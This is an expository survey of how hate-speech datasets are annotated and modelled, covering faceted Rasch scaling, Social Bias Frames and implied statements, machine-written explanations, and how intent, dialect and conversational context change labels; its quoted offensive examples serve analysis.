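Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, come from educational testing, where they separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The "faceted" version adds the strictness of the person who marks the answers. In Measuring Hate Speech, a comment takes the place of the pupil:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

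The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses answer k over the next milder answer, k−1. The terms on the right are:

- θ (theta), how hateful the comment is. This is the score the project wants.
- δ (delta), the difficulty of the question, or how hateful a comment must be before people tend to answer yes. It is −2.26 for disrespect and 3.11 for genocide.
- α (alpha), the annotator's "severity".
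- τ_k (tau), the extra hurdle for moving from answer k−1 to answer k. The model estimates these hurdles from the data, so it does not have to assume that the steps are equal.

The word "severity" is misleading here. It comes from exams, where a severe marker gives low marks. The equation subtracts α, so an annotator with a higher α also gives lower ratings and is less likely to call a comment hateful.

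Suppose a comment has a θ of 1.5, and the question has a δ of 0.5 and the answers "disagree", "neither" and "agree". The hurdles are −1 for moving up to "neither" and 1 for moving up to "agree". Ana has an α of −1 and Ben has an α of 1.

For Ana, the log odds of "neither" over "disagree" are 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 3, so "neither" is e³, or about 20, times as likely as "disagree". The log odds of "agree" over "neither" are 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1, so "agree" is about 2.7 times as likely as "neither". For Ben, the same sums give 1 and −1. Since each person's three probabilities must add up to 1, the results are:

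| | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (α = −1) | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| Ben (α = 1) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

For example, Ana will most likely agree that the comment is insulting, while Ben will most likely choose "neither" for the same comment. Ben would need to see a comment two units more hateful to answer as Ana does.

In practice, the software starts with only the answers and finds the values of θ, δ, α and τ that fit them best. An "agree" from Ben then raises a comment's score more than one from Ana, who agrees more easily, whereas a majority vote would count the two equally.

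Disagreement between Ana and Ben therefore doesn't mean their labels are bad, as long as each is consistent. Kennedy and colleagues reject inter-annotator agreement as the main test of quality and instead check each person's answers against the model. They dropped 3,524 annotators, almost a third, for reasons such as erratic answers, rarely naming any group, or skipping questions about themselves. Removing careless people is sensible, but people with sincere, unusual views can also look erratic, and removing those who don't fit the model makes the model appear to fit better.

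Using a single α also assumes that a person is equally strict about every target, but people may judge attacks on their own group differently. For this reason, *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) uses the same dataset to compare white annotators with annotators of colour.

### How well the scale works

The comment scores have a reliability of 0.94, so about 94% of their variation reflects differences between comments rather than measurement error. This is high, but it depends on the sample, since Kennedy and colleagues deliberately collected comments from the whole range, and comments that are far apart on the scale are easier to distinguish. They also say that allowing for dependence between ratings of the same comment would give a more accurate figure, which would probably be lower.

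They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to score new comments in two ways, and neither was clearly more accurate. When it predicted the ten answers and the Rasch model combined them, the correlation with the scale was 0.843, compared with 0.839 when it predicted the score directly. The ten-answer version also had a slightly smaller average error (0.849 against 0.861), but did worse on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily (1.117 against 1.078).

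The better argument for predicting ten answers is that they show a moderator why a comment scored highly, such as whether it dehumanises a group or calls for violence. Both versions have the advantage of adjusting for annotators, since the version that predicts the score directly learned from scores that were already adjusted.

On the usual yes-or-no question, the share of the dataset's annotators who called a comment hate speech had a correlation of only 0.60 with the comment's score. Some mismatch is inevitable, because a yes-or-no vote cannot separate a friendly comment from a neutral one when everybody answers "no" to both, or an insult from a call to murder when everybody answers "yes".

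### Can one line order all hate speech?

Using a single score means assuming that threats, insults and stereotypes differ in amount. This assumption is especially strong in the Rasch model, where two comments rated by the same people on all ten questions get scores that depend only on the sum of the answers. A comment that humiliates a group without threatening it can therefore get the same score as one that calmly calls for violence.

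Some evidence supports placing the ten questions on a single scale. Their answers all correlate positively with one another, and the questions' difficulties rise roughly as the theory predicts, from negative sentiment to genocide. But the correlations range from 0.31 to 0.93, so some of the questions have little in common. The levels are also less distinct than the theory suggests. Comments chosen to represent hostility and dehumanisation had similar average scores, as did those chosen for violence and genocide, and Kennedy and colleagues considered merging each pair.

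The Italian tweets are evidence against a single scale of severity, because a tweet's intensity was a poor guide to how insulting it was. Sanguinetti and colleagues labelled most tweets at every degree of intensity as not offensive, so people can call for discrimination, or even violence, without insulting anyone. The annotators agreed only moderately on offensiveness, but a pattern this broad is unlikely to be just noise.

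Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, chose several dimensions from the start. They interviewed seven researchers who had studied or experienced online hate speech, identified eight facets in their answers, and wrote questions about three of them: content, target and impact. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, combined the labels of 18 datasets and also made intensity one facet among others, such as target and directness.

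A single scale is probably good enough for sorting a moderator's queue, since a call to murder should come before a stereotype however different they are. It is less useful for deciding what to do next, because a threat may need to be reported to the police, while a stereotype may call for a reply. Moderators can make that choice only if they keep the ten answers along with the score.

Equal distances on the scale represent equal changes in the log odds of people's answers. They do not represent equal differences in harm, although the comparison with a thermometer suggests that they do. The supportive example is 2.49 units below the neutral one, while the genocidal example is only 1.79 units above the biased one. Yet the difference in harm is greater between prejudice and calling for mass killing than between kindness and neutrality.

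Counter speech is the level that fits least well on a single scale. In theory it is the furthest from genocide, yet the example about Muslims scores −0.82, close to neutral and well short of the offer of friendship at −2.99. This is only one comment, but there is a plausible reason for its score. The writer defends Muslims by saying that a "christian USA" has over 50,000 gun deaths a year. Annotators answer questions about "the group(s) you previously identified", so an annotator who named both religions has to give one answer for a group the writer defends and a group the writer criticises. Counter speech can also be furious, which lowers its sentiment rating. Praise is a better candidate for the opposite of hate. Counter speech is a response to someone else's abuse, so a separate category, as in CAD, suits it better than a place at the end of a scale.

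### Language models on the same scale

The Rasch model should allow new raters to join without changing what the scores mean. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested this in *Rating the Raters* by having nine large language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer the same ten questions.

On the human scale, all nine models had a lower α than the median person, so they rated text as hateful more readily. Across a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to have a higher α (correlation 0.52).

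When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' answers alone, it ranked 5,990 comments in almost the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.916). The spacing of the questions differed at the severe end. A comment had to be much more extreme before the models answered that it dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide, apparently because they interpreted these questions more literally. But they applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers would suggest. Using different raters therefore changes the distances on the scale but seems to leave the order of the comments mostly intact.

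A comment should have to be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than "agree", so the thresholds τ should rise from one answer to the next. In the models' answers to the same three severe questions, on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds followed no consistent order. The models still agreed well with one another, with an alpha of 0.758 on violence, so high agreement does not guarantee that the steps of a scale work. People had trouble with these steps too, and the dataset's creators eventually reduced the five answers about genocide to two. Perhaps degrees of agreement add little there because a comment either calls for mass killing or doesn't.

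The models' strictness also varied by target. All nine were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall α predicted, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. Reversing the order of the questions also made the four least capable models significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. In the worst case, the odds of moving up to the next answer fell by almost half. A single α per rater cannot capture these differences, though the same method did detect them.

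### When raters fall into two camps

A score in the middle of a scale can come from people who all chose the middle, or from two groups at opposite ends. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an Opposition Index to tell these cases apart:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of annotators who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. If six people rate a post 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. If all six choose 1, the average is still 1 but the index is 0. In one real post, the writer objects to men calling their girlfriends demeaning names. Three people rated it 0 for offensiveness and two rated it 2, perhaps because it repeats the names, which gives an index of 0.8. The average is also 0.8, close to the middle rating of 1, which nobody chose.

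Zhang and Çöltekin then tried to predict disagreement from the text alone, using ratings from Measuring Hate Speech, Social Bias Frames and a dataset of toxic comments. Predicted and actual variance correlated at about 0.3 to 0.45. On Measuring Hate Speech, the best method reached 0.454, only slightly above the 0.435 of a baseline that had merged the answers into two classes. For the most divided posts, where the true index was close to 1, the predictions were around 0.4. Prediction was difficult partly because many posts had only four or five ratings, so a single unusual annotator could change the target a great deal, and partly because the text contains no information about who rated it.

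Their variance measure treats the steps between ratings as equal, so it has the same problem as averages. The index avoids this, but it still depends on what the middle answer means. The three answers are "no", "maybe" and "yes" in Social Bias Frames, and "no", "unclear" and "yes" for the hate speech question in Measuring Hate Speech. Zhang and Çöltekin treat both as scales of increasing severity, but an annotator who answers "unclear" is expressing doubt about a comment that may well be either harmless or extremely hateful.

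## Spelling out what is implied: Social Bias Frames

In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2020) had annotators write a short sentence stating what a post suggests about people, which a severity score and the label "implicit" both leave out. The paper's first example is "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women," from which Sap and colleagues expect most listeners to infer that women are less qualified.

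### Why categories were not enough

Sap and colleagues argue that people rarely state a prejudice outright, and that what they imply is too varied for a list of categories. Another of their examples is the remark that an all-Muslim film was a "box office bomb", which links Muslims to terrorism. Labelling the remark as implicit, offensive and about Muslims would leave out that link, because the same labels would fit a remark implying that Muslims oppress women.

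The researchers also had practical reasons. A written explanation, unlike a bare label, gives a moderator something to check against the post. Writing software could show users what a draft implies, which might increase their empathy for the group concerned. Finally, Sap and colleagues worried about detectors that learn to associate African-American dialect with toxicity. They did not test whether their schema reduces this bias, and they warn that their own labels may contain it.

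### The seven questions

A "frame" is a set of answers to seven questions about one post. Asterisks mark illustrative answers for the sentence about hiring women. The other two answers follow Sap and colleagues.

| Question | Allowed answers | Who answers it | "We shouldn't lower our standards…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the post offend anyone? | yes, maybe, no | every annotator | yes* |
| Did the writer mean to offend? | yes, probably, probably not, no | every annotator | probably not* |
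| Is it lewd or sexual? | yes, maybe, no | every annotator | no* |
| Does the offence involve a group? | yes, or no (individual only) | those who answered "yes" or "maybe" to the first question | yes* |
| Which group? | free text, with a list of suggestions | those who answered "yes" to the group question | women |
| What does the post imply about the group? | free text in a simple pattern | the same | women are less qualified |
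| Does the writer seem to belong to the group? | yes, maybe, no | the same | no* |

The first two questions can have different answers. In one post, the writer jokes about being unable to pronounce Korean artists' names. The post is labelled offensive but not meant to offend, and its implied statement is that Koreans "have weird names".

The group question separates insults to one person from insults that draw on a group's social standing. Swearing at a man counts as an insult to him alone unless it includes a homophobic slur, which involves a group. Social Bias Frames therefore records the slur's wider target, which Waseem and colleagues' typology loses, but does not record that the writer was addressing one person.

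For each group, annotators write two to four implied statements in a pattern such as "women are" plus an adjective, or "gay men" plus a verb. One joke about Black people puns on "shooting up" drugs, and its implied statements are "do drugs", "kill people" and "commit shootings".

The last question is about in-group language, such as a reclaimed slur or a joke at the writer's own expense. Annotators don't know who the writer is, so they can only give their impression. COBRA Frames, a later schema, adds the speaker and the situation.

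### The corpus

The team applied the schema to 44,671 English posts and called the result the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC).

| Source | Posts |
|---|---|
| Three Reddit forums for offensive jokes | 13,934 |
| A collection of possible microaggressions (subtle everyday slights) | 2,011 |
| Tweets from Founta and colleagues | 11,864 |
| Tweets from Davidson and colleagues | 3,008 |
| Tweets from Waseem and Hovy | 1,816 |
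| Gab | 3,715 |
| Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum | 4,016 |
| The Reddit forums r/Incels and r/MensRights | 4,308 |

Three crowdworkers from the United States or Canada labelled each post. Across all the workers, 82% were white and 4% were Black, so the implied statements about Black people are mostly white workers' interpretations of the posts.

The corpus has 147,139 rows, which Sap and colleagues call tuples. Each row combines the answers to the closed questions with at most one group and one implied statement, so a post with several statements fills several rows. Annotators named 1,414 groups and wrote 34,333 distinct pairs of a group and a statement. Each pair occurs with between two and three posts on average. Stereotypes are repetitive by nature, so a model can sometimes match the annotators by repeating a common one without understanding the post.

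### How far annotators agreed

| Question | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 76% | 0.51 |
| Meant to offend | 75% | 0.46 |
| Lewd | 94% | 0.62 |
| Involves a group | 74% | 0.48 |
| Which group | 80% | 0.50 |
| In-group language | 94% | 0.17 |

Annotators agreed on 94% of posts for both lewdness and in-group language, but alpha is far lower for in-group language. Only 4.6% of the answers to that question were positive, and two people answering "yes" at random that often would agree on 91% of posts. Sap and colleagues also consider the question unusually subtle.

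Social Bias Frames describes its average alpha of 0.45 as substantially higher than in earlier work, citing 0.22 from Ross and colleagues. The comparison is weak because Ross and colleagues used 20 tweets about one controversial topic. SBIC mixes posts from neo-Nazi forums with ordinary tweets, so it probably contains more easy cases.

The paper gives no agreement figure for the implied statement, the most original part of the schema. Such a figure would be hard to calculate. One annotator might write "women are less capable" and another "women can't do the job", and a measure that requires identical answers would count this as disagreement.

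### Training a model to fill in the frame

Sap and colleagues turned each frame into one line of text, with the post first and then the answers in the order annotators gave them. Each yes-or-no answer is a single invented word, with one for "offensive" and another for "not offensive". The group and the implied statement are in ordinary English.

The team then trained GPT and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI, to predict each word of the line from the words before it. Training minimises this loss:

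loss = −Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word. If p is 1, the word adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a p of 0.01 adds 4.6. A harmless post has no group or implied statement, so those parts of the line are missing and add nothing to the loss. This lets one model learn from a hierarchical schema in which many questions don't apply.

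Before training, Sap and colleagues counted "maybe" and "probably" as yes and "probably not" as no, which reduced the four levels of intent to two. The order of the answers matters because the model predicts whether a post is offensive before it generates what the post implies. The researchers left other orders to later research.

The simplest way to annotate a new post is to generate the most probable next word at each step. The output can contradict itself, for example by marking a post as inoffensive and then as offensive to a group. To prevent this, the team used constrained decoding, which keeps the generated text, recalculates the probability of each yes-or-no answer, and picks the most probable combination that the schema allows. This left every reported F1 on the test set unchanged to three decimal places.

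### How well GPT-2 did

These are GPT-2's test results on the closed questions:

| Question | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 0.898 | 0.702 | 0.788 |
| Meant to offend | 0.908 | 0.692 | 0.786 |
| Lewd | 0.845 | 0.773 | 0.807 |
| Involves a group | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.699 |

There is no test score for in-group language, presumably because the model never answered "yes".

The F1 for groups is poor evidence that GPT-2 had learned to tell whether an offensive post involved a group, because it covers only the "yes" answers, which are common. The paper reports that they make up 66.6% of the development set, the posts used to tune the models. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.80 there, while GPT-2 scored 0.67. Even at the corpus-wide rate of 50.9%, always answering "yes" would give 0.67. For offensiveness, it would give only 0.59 on the development set, where GPT-2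 reached 0.77.

Sap and colleagues compared GPT-2's free-text answers with the annotators' using two measures that range from 0 to 1. BLEU is based on how many of the single words and two-word sequences in the output also occur in a reference answer. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that the output and the reference answer share in the same order. GPT-2 scored 0.770 on BLEU and 0.713 on ROUGE-L for naming the group, but 0.522 and 0.465 for the implied statement.

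The researchers also read a few hand-picked outputs, which don't show how common each error was. GPT-2 did well when the post's wording was close to the stereotype. For an insult that called a liberal a "libtard", it generated "liberals are stupid", as an annotator had. Otherwise it tended to produce generic stereotypes about the group. In one tweet, the writer sneered that after Hamas won an election in Gaza there would never be another. Annotators wrote that the tweet portrays Muslims as authoritarian, but GPT-2 generated "muslims are terrorists". In another post, a teacher calls a Black pupil a disgrace to his race for missing the bin with a paper ball. Annotators recognised the stereotype that Black men should be good at basketball, while GPT-2 generated "black people are trash".

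### Scoring a sentence against other sentences

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether an implied statement is right. Suppose the only reference is "women are less qualified":

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| women are more qualified | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| female applicants are weaker | 0 | 0.25 |

The first output means the opposite of the reference, yet its BLEU score is close to GPT-2's average. The second is a fair paraphrase but scores 0. Additional references reduce the problem because one may contain the same words as the output, but a few annotators cannot anticipate every wording.

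Measures that compare meaning have not solved this. In *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024) had language models explain English posts about women, nearly all of them from SBIC. They compared the models' statements with human ones using BERTScore, which compares texts through BERT's numerical representations of their words. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 0.82, and the researchers took scores at this level to mean that the statements matched. But when they checked 150 posts by hand, half of the statements were wrong. In one post, a man complains that his wife thinks "sandwich making machine" is a sexist pet name, and Mistral's output was that the text makes no generalisation about women.

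Muti and colleagues also compared what different people wrote about the same comment. For each of 75 misogynistic Facebook comments in Italian, an expert and one of three students wrote down what the comment implied. Their statements had a BLEU score of 0.437 and a BERTScore of 0.685 when compared with each other. The Italian and English scores are not comparable, but the BLEU score suggests that even competent annotators share only some of their wording.

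### Jokes and the American viewpoint

ElSherief and colleagues criticise SBIC for its lack of variety, writing that 31% of its posts are questions leading up to a mean joke. This figure may instead be the share of posts from the three joke forums, since those forums supply 31.2% of the corpus and not every joke in it is a question. Their main point still holds, because jokes were also the most common kind of post in Wiegand and colleagues' sample from the corpus.

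Sap and colleagues acknowledge that their view of bias is a US one. This limits implied statements more than labels such as "lewd", because annotators have to know a stereotype to write it down. In Muti and colleagues' Italian data, for example, a commenter writes that "Pozzi" was better, and that although she didn't sing, the job was the same. Moana Pozzi was a famous porn actress, so the comment insults another woman by implying she is promiscuous. Llama 3 8B interpreted it to mean that Pozzi was the better singer, and many American annotators would probably make the same mistake. About two-thirds of the model's statements for 150 Italian comments were wrong.

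### Implied statements in Latent Hatred

ElSherief and colleagues extended implied statements beyond stereotypes to threats, incitement and the other classes of their taxonomy. Two annotators named the target group and wrote an implied statement for each of the 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets. The team then trained GPT and GPT-2 to generate the target group and the implied statement. GPT-2 did slightly better, but the method for choosing output words affected the results more than the choice of model.

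| GPT-2's method | BLEU, average of both references | BLEU, closer reference |
|---|---|---|
| most probable next word | 0.423 | 0.593 |
| beam search, which compares several possible sentences | 0.589 | 0.753 |

The columns differ by about 0.17 in both rows, so a statement's score depends heavily on which annotator's wording it is compared with. These scores are not directly comparable with those for SBIC, because there GPT-2 had to predict whether a post was offensive at all, while every tweet here was known to be hateful. A model trained only on hateful tweets has no examples of posts that imply nothing, so it may well generate hateful implications for harmless ones.

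ElSherief and colleagues suggest that the scores may understate GPT-2's performance, because its statements often matched the annotators' in meaning. Some of their examples support this. For a tweet about Muslims wanting to kill, GPT-2 wrote "muslims are killers" and the annotator wrote "muslims are violent". Other matches are more doubtful. The writer of one tweet wishes that "a man with a gun" had been present and tells white people that "they" hate them. GPT-2 named white people as the target and wrote "white people are hated", whereas the annotator named non-white people and wrote "non-whites hate whites". The two sentences have nearly the same meaning, but GPT-2 labeled the group the writer wants to protect as the group under attack.

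The annotator's own statement also leaves out the worst part of the tweet, the wish for a gunman, and includes only the claim used to justify the violence. A sentence about what a group is or does can express a stereotype better than a threat, so the separate class label is still necessary.

### Filling in the missing steps

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *HARE*, argue that implied statements skip too many steps for a model to learn from them. In SBIC, the joke "How dark is my humour? It picks cotton" has the implied statement "black folks are slaves". To connect the two, a reader has to notice the pun on "dark" and know about slavery on American cotton plantations, but the annotation includes neither step.

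Another of their examples, a joke about Anne Frank's silence since her death, has a different problem. One of its implied statements is that Jewish people "were victims of a genocide", which is a historical fact. The joke is offensive because it mocks her death, and the pattern has no way to record mockery.

To fill in the steps, the team had GPT-3.5 write explanations and trained smaller models on them. In one version, Fr-HARE, GPT-3.5 received only the post. In the other, Co-HARE, it also received the target group and implied statement from the annotators and had to explain how the post led to them. If GPT-3.5 then classified the post wrongly, the team discarded the explanation and trained on the label alone. The table gives F1 on offensive or hateful posts for two of their five models.

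| Model and dataset | Label only | Label, group and implied statement | Fr-HARE | Co-HARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 large, SBIC | 0.828 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Flan-T5 large, Latent Hatred | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.746 | 0.767 |
| GPT-2 large, SBIC | 0.827 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.857 |
| GPT-2 large, Latent Hatred | 0.667 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.716 |

Across all five models and both datasets, adding the human-written answers changed F1 by −1.4 to +1.7 points. The better version of HARE gained 1.3 to 4.9 points over training on the label alone.

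The gain that Yang and colleagues attribute to better reasoning may have other causes. They used four explanations for each SBIC post and eight for each tweet, all written by GPT-3.5, a much larger model, so the small models had more text to learn from and gained some of GPT-3.5's knowledge. The trained models also give their answer before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have guided the answer. Fr-HARE did nearly as well as Co-HARE without any human-written implied statements, which suggests that these statements added little to detection once machine-written explanations were available.

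The evidence that HARE's explanations are better is also limited. GPT-4 graded them on 50 posts that every method had classified correctly, and no people took part. A correct label does not guarantee a correct explanation. In one SBIC joke, white people own pets because they can't own people any more. Annotators wrote that it implies "black people should be slaves". GPT-3.5's explanation identified the reference to slavery but criticised the joke for a "harmful stereotype about white people". A filter that checks only the label would keep this explanation, because the post is offensive.

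### Do implied statements help moderators?

*BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether implied statements are useful to people. In the study, 454 crowdworkers played the role of moderators and judged 30 posts from SBIC: ten that were easy, ten that were subtly toxic, and ten that looked toxic but were not. There were four conditions: no explanation, the target group alone, an explanation by GPT-3.5, and an explanation written by the researchers.

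On the subtly toxic posts, the researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, and GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4. Naming only the targeted group did not improve accuracy, although participants given the group's name took about four seconds longer per post than those without help. This is direct evidence that the implied statement can improve accuracy when the target label alone does not, at least if the statement is good.

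A wrong explanation of what a post implies can mislead readers. GPT-3.5 explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly. It described one of the others as harmless, and 39.8% of the participants who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation.

Even with a correct explanation for every post, participants judged the subtly toxic ones correctly only 64.1% of the time. Some may have understood the implication and still thought the post should stay up. The scoring also lowered this figure, because leaving a post up with a warning counted as judging it non-toxic. With only ten posts in each group, the results may depend a good deal on which posts the researchers chose.

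### Do people accept what newer models write?

Automatic scores cannot settle this, and several recent studies have added human judgements. In *Unveiling Stereotypes*, Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues (2025) used BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore to evaluate implied stereotypes written by language models. They also checked a sample by hand because the task is so subjective.

Nghiem and colleagues had crowdworkers compare explanations from two models for 342 social media posts. The workers preferred Llama's explanations of normal posts by about three to one, but had no clear preference for offensive or hateful ones. These preferences don't show whether the workers accepted either explanation, and both models were given the correct label in advance. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini judged that over 96% of the explanations fitted the label their model had chosen. That is weak evidence of understanding,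 because the training method relies on the models explaining wrong labels too.

In *The “r” in “woman” stands for rights*, Muti, Emmery and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on implicit misogyny. The models had to choose the relevant social dynamics from a list and mark the words that showed them. The models mostly relied on associations between words, much as GPT-2 had in 2020.

The most direct evidence comes from *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, October 2026), which Sap co-authored. The study tested whether Llama 3.1 8B explains misogyny better when given passages from Wikipedia, a slang dictionary or two feminist books. Two of the researchers rated explanations for 100 English posts, mostly from SBIC, and 100 Italian comments, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They gave 2 to a faithful explanation, 1 to a partly correct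 one, and 0 to an unsupported one.

| Information given to Llama | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| nothing extra | 1.35 | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| slang dictionary | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| feminist books | 1.36 | 0.93 |

In Italian, then, even the best source's explanations were rated below partly correct on average. The raters could also reject every explanation of a post as incorrect, and did so in 61 of 200 judgements in Italian and 19 of 200 in English. The English posts were easier because many contained slurs or explicit jokes.

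Wikipedia sometimes supplied background that Italian commenters assumed readers knew. After the murder of the Italian student Giulia Cecchettin, her sister Elena spoke publicly about violence against women, and a commenter replied that dignity means silence. Without the Wikipedia article on the murder, Llama wrote that the comment implied women are exploited to attract audiences. When given the article, it wrote "women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified", which is much closer to the implied meaning.

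When the raters preferred one kind of explanation, they chose one with extra information in 88 of 106 Italian judgements and 86 of 113 English ones. These counts exaggerate the benefit, because each post had on average between two and three explanations with extra information and only one without it. If all the explanations had been equally good, raters would still have chosen one with extra information about 70% of the time in Italian and 67% in English. They actually did so 83% and 76% of the time.

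The ratings also depend on the raters. Before discussion, their agreement (kappa) on faithfulness was 0.51 in Italian and 0.45 in English, and on preference about 0.3. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may well write better explanations.

Better explanations did not always come with better detection. In English, the feminist books led to the highest-rated explanations, but Llama recognised only 72% of the misogynistic posts with the books, compared with 97% without any extra information.

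## Intent, speaker and context

Some labels depend on what a writer meant, who the writer is, or what somebody had said just before. Annotators usually cannot look these things up the way they can look up a murder in the news or the meaning of a slang word.

### What the writer meant

The psychologist Dan Olweus defined bullying by repetition, an intention to harm and an imbalance of power, and researchers often base their definitions of cyberbullying on these criteria. Van Hee and colleagues started from them but did not require their annotators to apply any of the three. A single post can humiliate a victim repeatedly because it stays online, and power is hard to judge between anonymous accounts. Intention is also hard to judge, because people easily misread each other online and annotators often see too little of the conversation. Their working definition therefore covers any text that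 is aggressive or hurtful towards a victim, whatever its writer meant.

Annotators for *Social Bias Frames* labeled the intent they perceived on a four-step scale from "yes" to "no". They may not have distinguished it from offensiveness. They answered positively 44.8% of the time for offensiveness and 43.4% for intent, and GPT-2 later reached almost the same F1 on both. The two labels could still differ on individual posts, but most annotators probably assumed that an offensive post was meant to offend. They would often have been right in this corpus, since nearly a third of it comes from forums for offensive jokes.

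Caselli and colleagues built intent into the definition of abuse. They noticed that dictionaries describe abusive language as insulting and hurtful, which suggests that the writer has a purpose, but describe offensive language by the displeasure it causes the reader. They also suggest that OLID's label "targeted" can be read as an intention to offend or debase somebody. This inference is risky because a tactless remark can have a target without being meant to offend.

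Tsai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Conflicts in Social Media Posts*, collected remarks whose writers denied meaning offence. They searched Twitter for replies like "Didn't mean to offend you" and traced each thread back. In one thread, a user writes "I hear losing weight helps reduce knee pain". Another replies "You don't know one thing about me", and the first then denies meaning any offence. The writer may have wanted to help, an outsider may suspect a jibe about weight, and the person addressed was evidently hurt. These are separate facts, and annotators have direct access only to their own impression.

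Crowdworkers imagined themselves as the person addressed and rated each remark's offensiveness from 0 to 100. With a cut-off of 50, 1,306 of 2,401 remarks (54%) counted as offensive. The median rating was about 54, so a slightly different cut-off could change this share a lot. The search phrase is also weak evidence, because people who meant to offend often deny that they did, and polite people may use the phrase with someone who took no offence.

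Whether intent or effect matters more depends on the decision. A platform considering a ban has good reason to care what the writer meant. If it only wants to hide a reply from the person it addresses, the reply's effect on that person matters more, and perceived intent is a poor guide to that effect.

### Who is speaking

Some communities have reclaimed slurs once used against them, such as "queer", but these words can still offend when an outsider says them. The speaker's dialect also matters. In African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, "I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary way to say "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that the Perspective API gave the AAE version a toxicity score of 95% and the other version less than 10%.

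Sap and colleagues then estimated the dialect of tweets from their vocabulary. In the dataset of Davidson and colleagues, the estimated probability of African American English (AAE) correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. A classifier trained on that dataset wrongly flagged 46% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The correlation alone doesn't prove that annotators were biased, because the AAE tweets might have been ruder. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects.

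Their experiment tests the annotators more directly. They collected ratings for 1,351 tweets, balanced by dialect, label and source dataset. Each tweet received five ratings in each of three conditions, with different crowdworkers in each condition. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third also saw its author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. The table gives the answers for AAE tweets.

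| What workers saw | Offensive to anyone: yes | Offensive to anyone: maybe | Offensive to you: yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 26.9% |
| tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 23.2% |
| tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings of offensiveness to anyone. For offensiveness to the workers themselves, only race had a significant effect.

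However, the instructions for the two informed groups also stated that certain words, including a reclaimed slur, are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some workers may simply have followed that hint. Sap and colleagues add that about three-quarters of the workers were white and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment therefore shows that labels depend on what annotators know or hear about the writer, but not which labels are right. Ratings by AAE speakers would be better evidence of that. Still, the control group's labels are hard to defend when they are based on words that AAE speakers use without offence.

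Giving annotators this information outside an experiment is difficult. A tweet's estimated dialect correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether its author identified as African American, so a platform that guessed race from vocabulary would often be wrong. The question about in-group language in *Social Bias Frames* has a similar weakness. Annotators have to guess from the wording whether the writer belongs to the group, but how they should read the wording depends on whether the writer does. This may help explain why they agreed so little on the question.

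### What the conversation changes

Two research teams had people label the same posts with and without the preceding conversation, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, used 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group of crowdworkers saw each comment alone, and another also saw the discussion's title and the comment it replied to. Context made more comments look toxic. For example, "Great argument!" is hard to judge until the reader sees that it replied to a comment that had called somebody "inherently stupid".

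In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets from the dataset of Founta and colleagues. The workers could see the earlier tweets in each thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the 8,018 tweets without that context. In this study, workers labelled fewer tweets as abusive when they could see the context. For example, "I'm f\*\*\*ing hanging up now" sounds aggressive alone, but it is a joke in reply to somebody planning an angry phone call.

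| | Wikipedia | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or toxic when shown alone | 11 of 250 (4.4%) | 1,472 of 8,018 (18%) |
| Abusive or toxic in context | 16 of 250 (6.4%) | 800 of 8,018 (10%) |
| Label removed by context | 4 of 11 | about 870 of 1,472 |
| Label added by context | 9 of 239 | about 200 of 6,546 |

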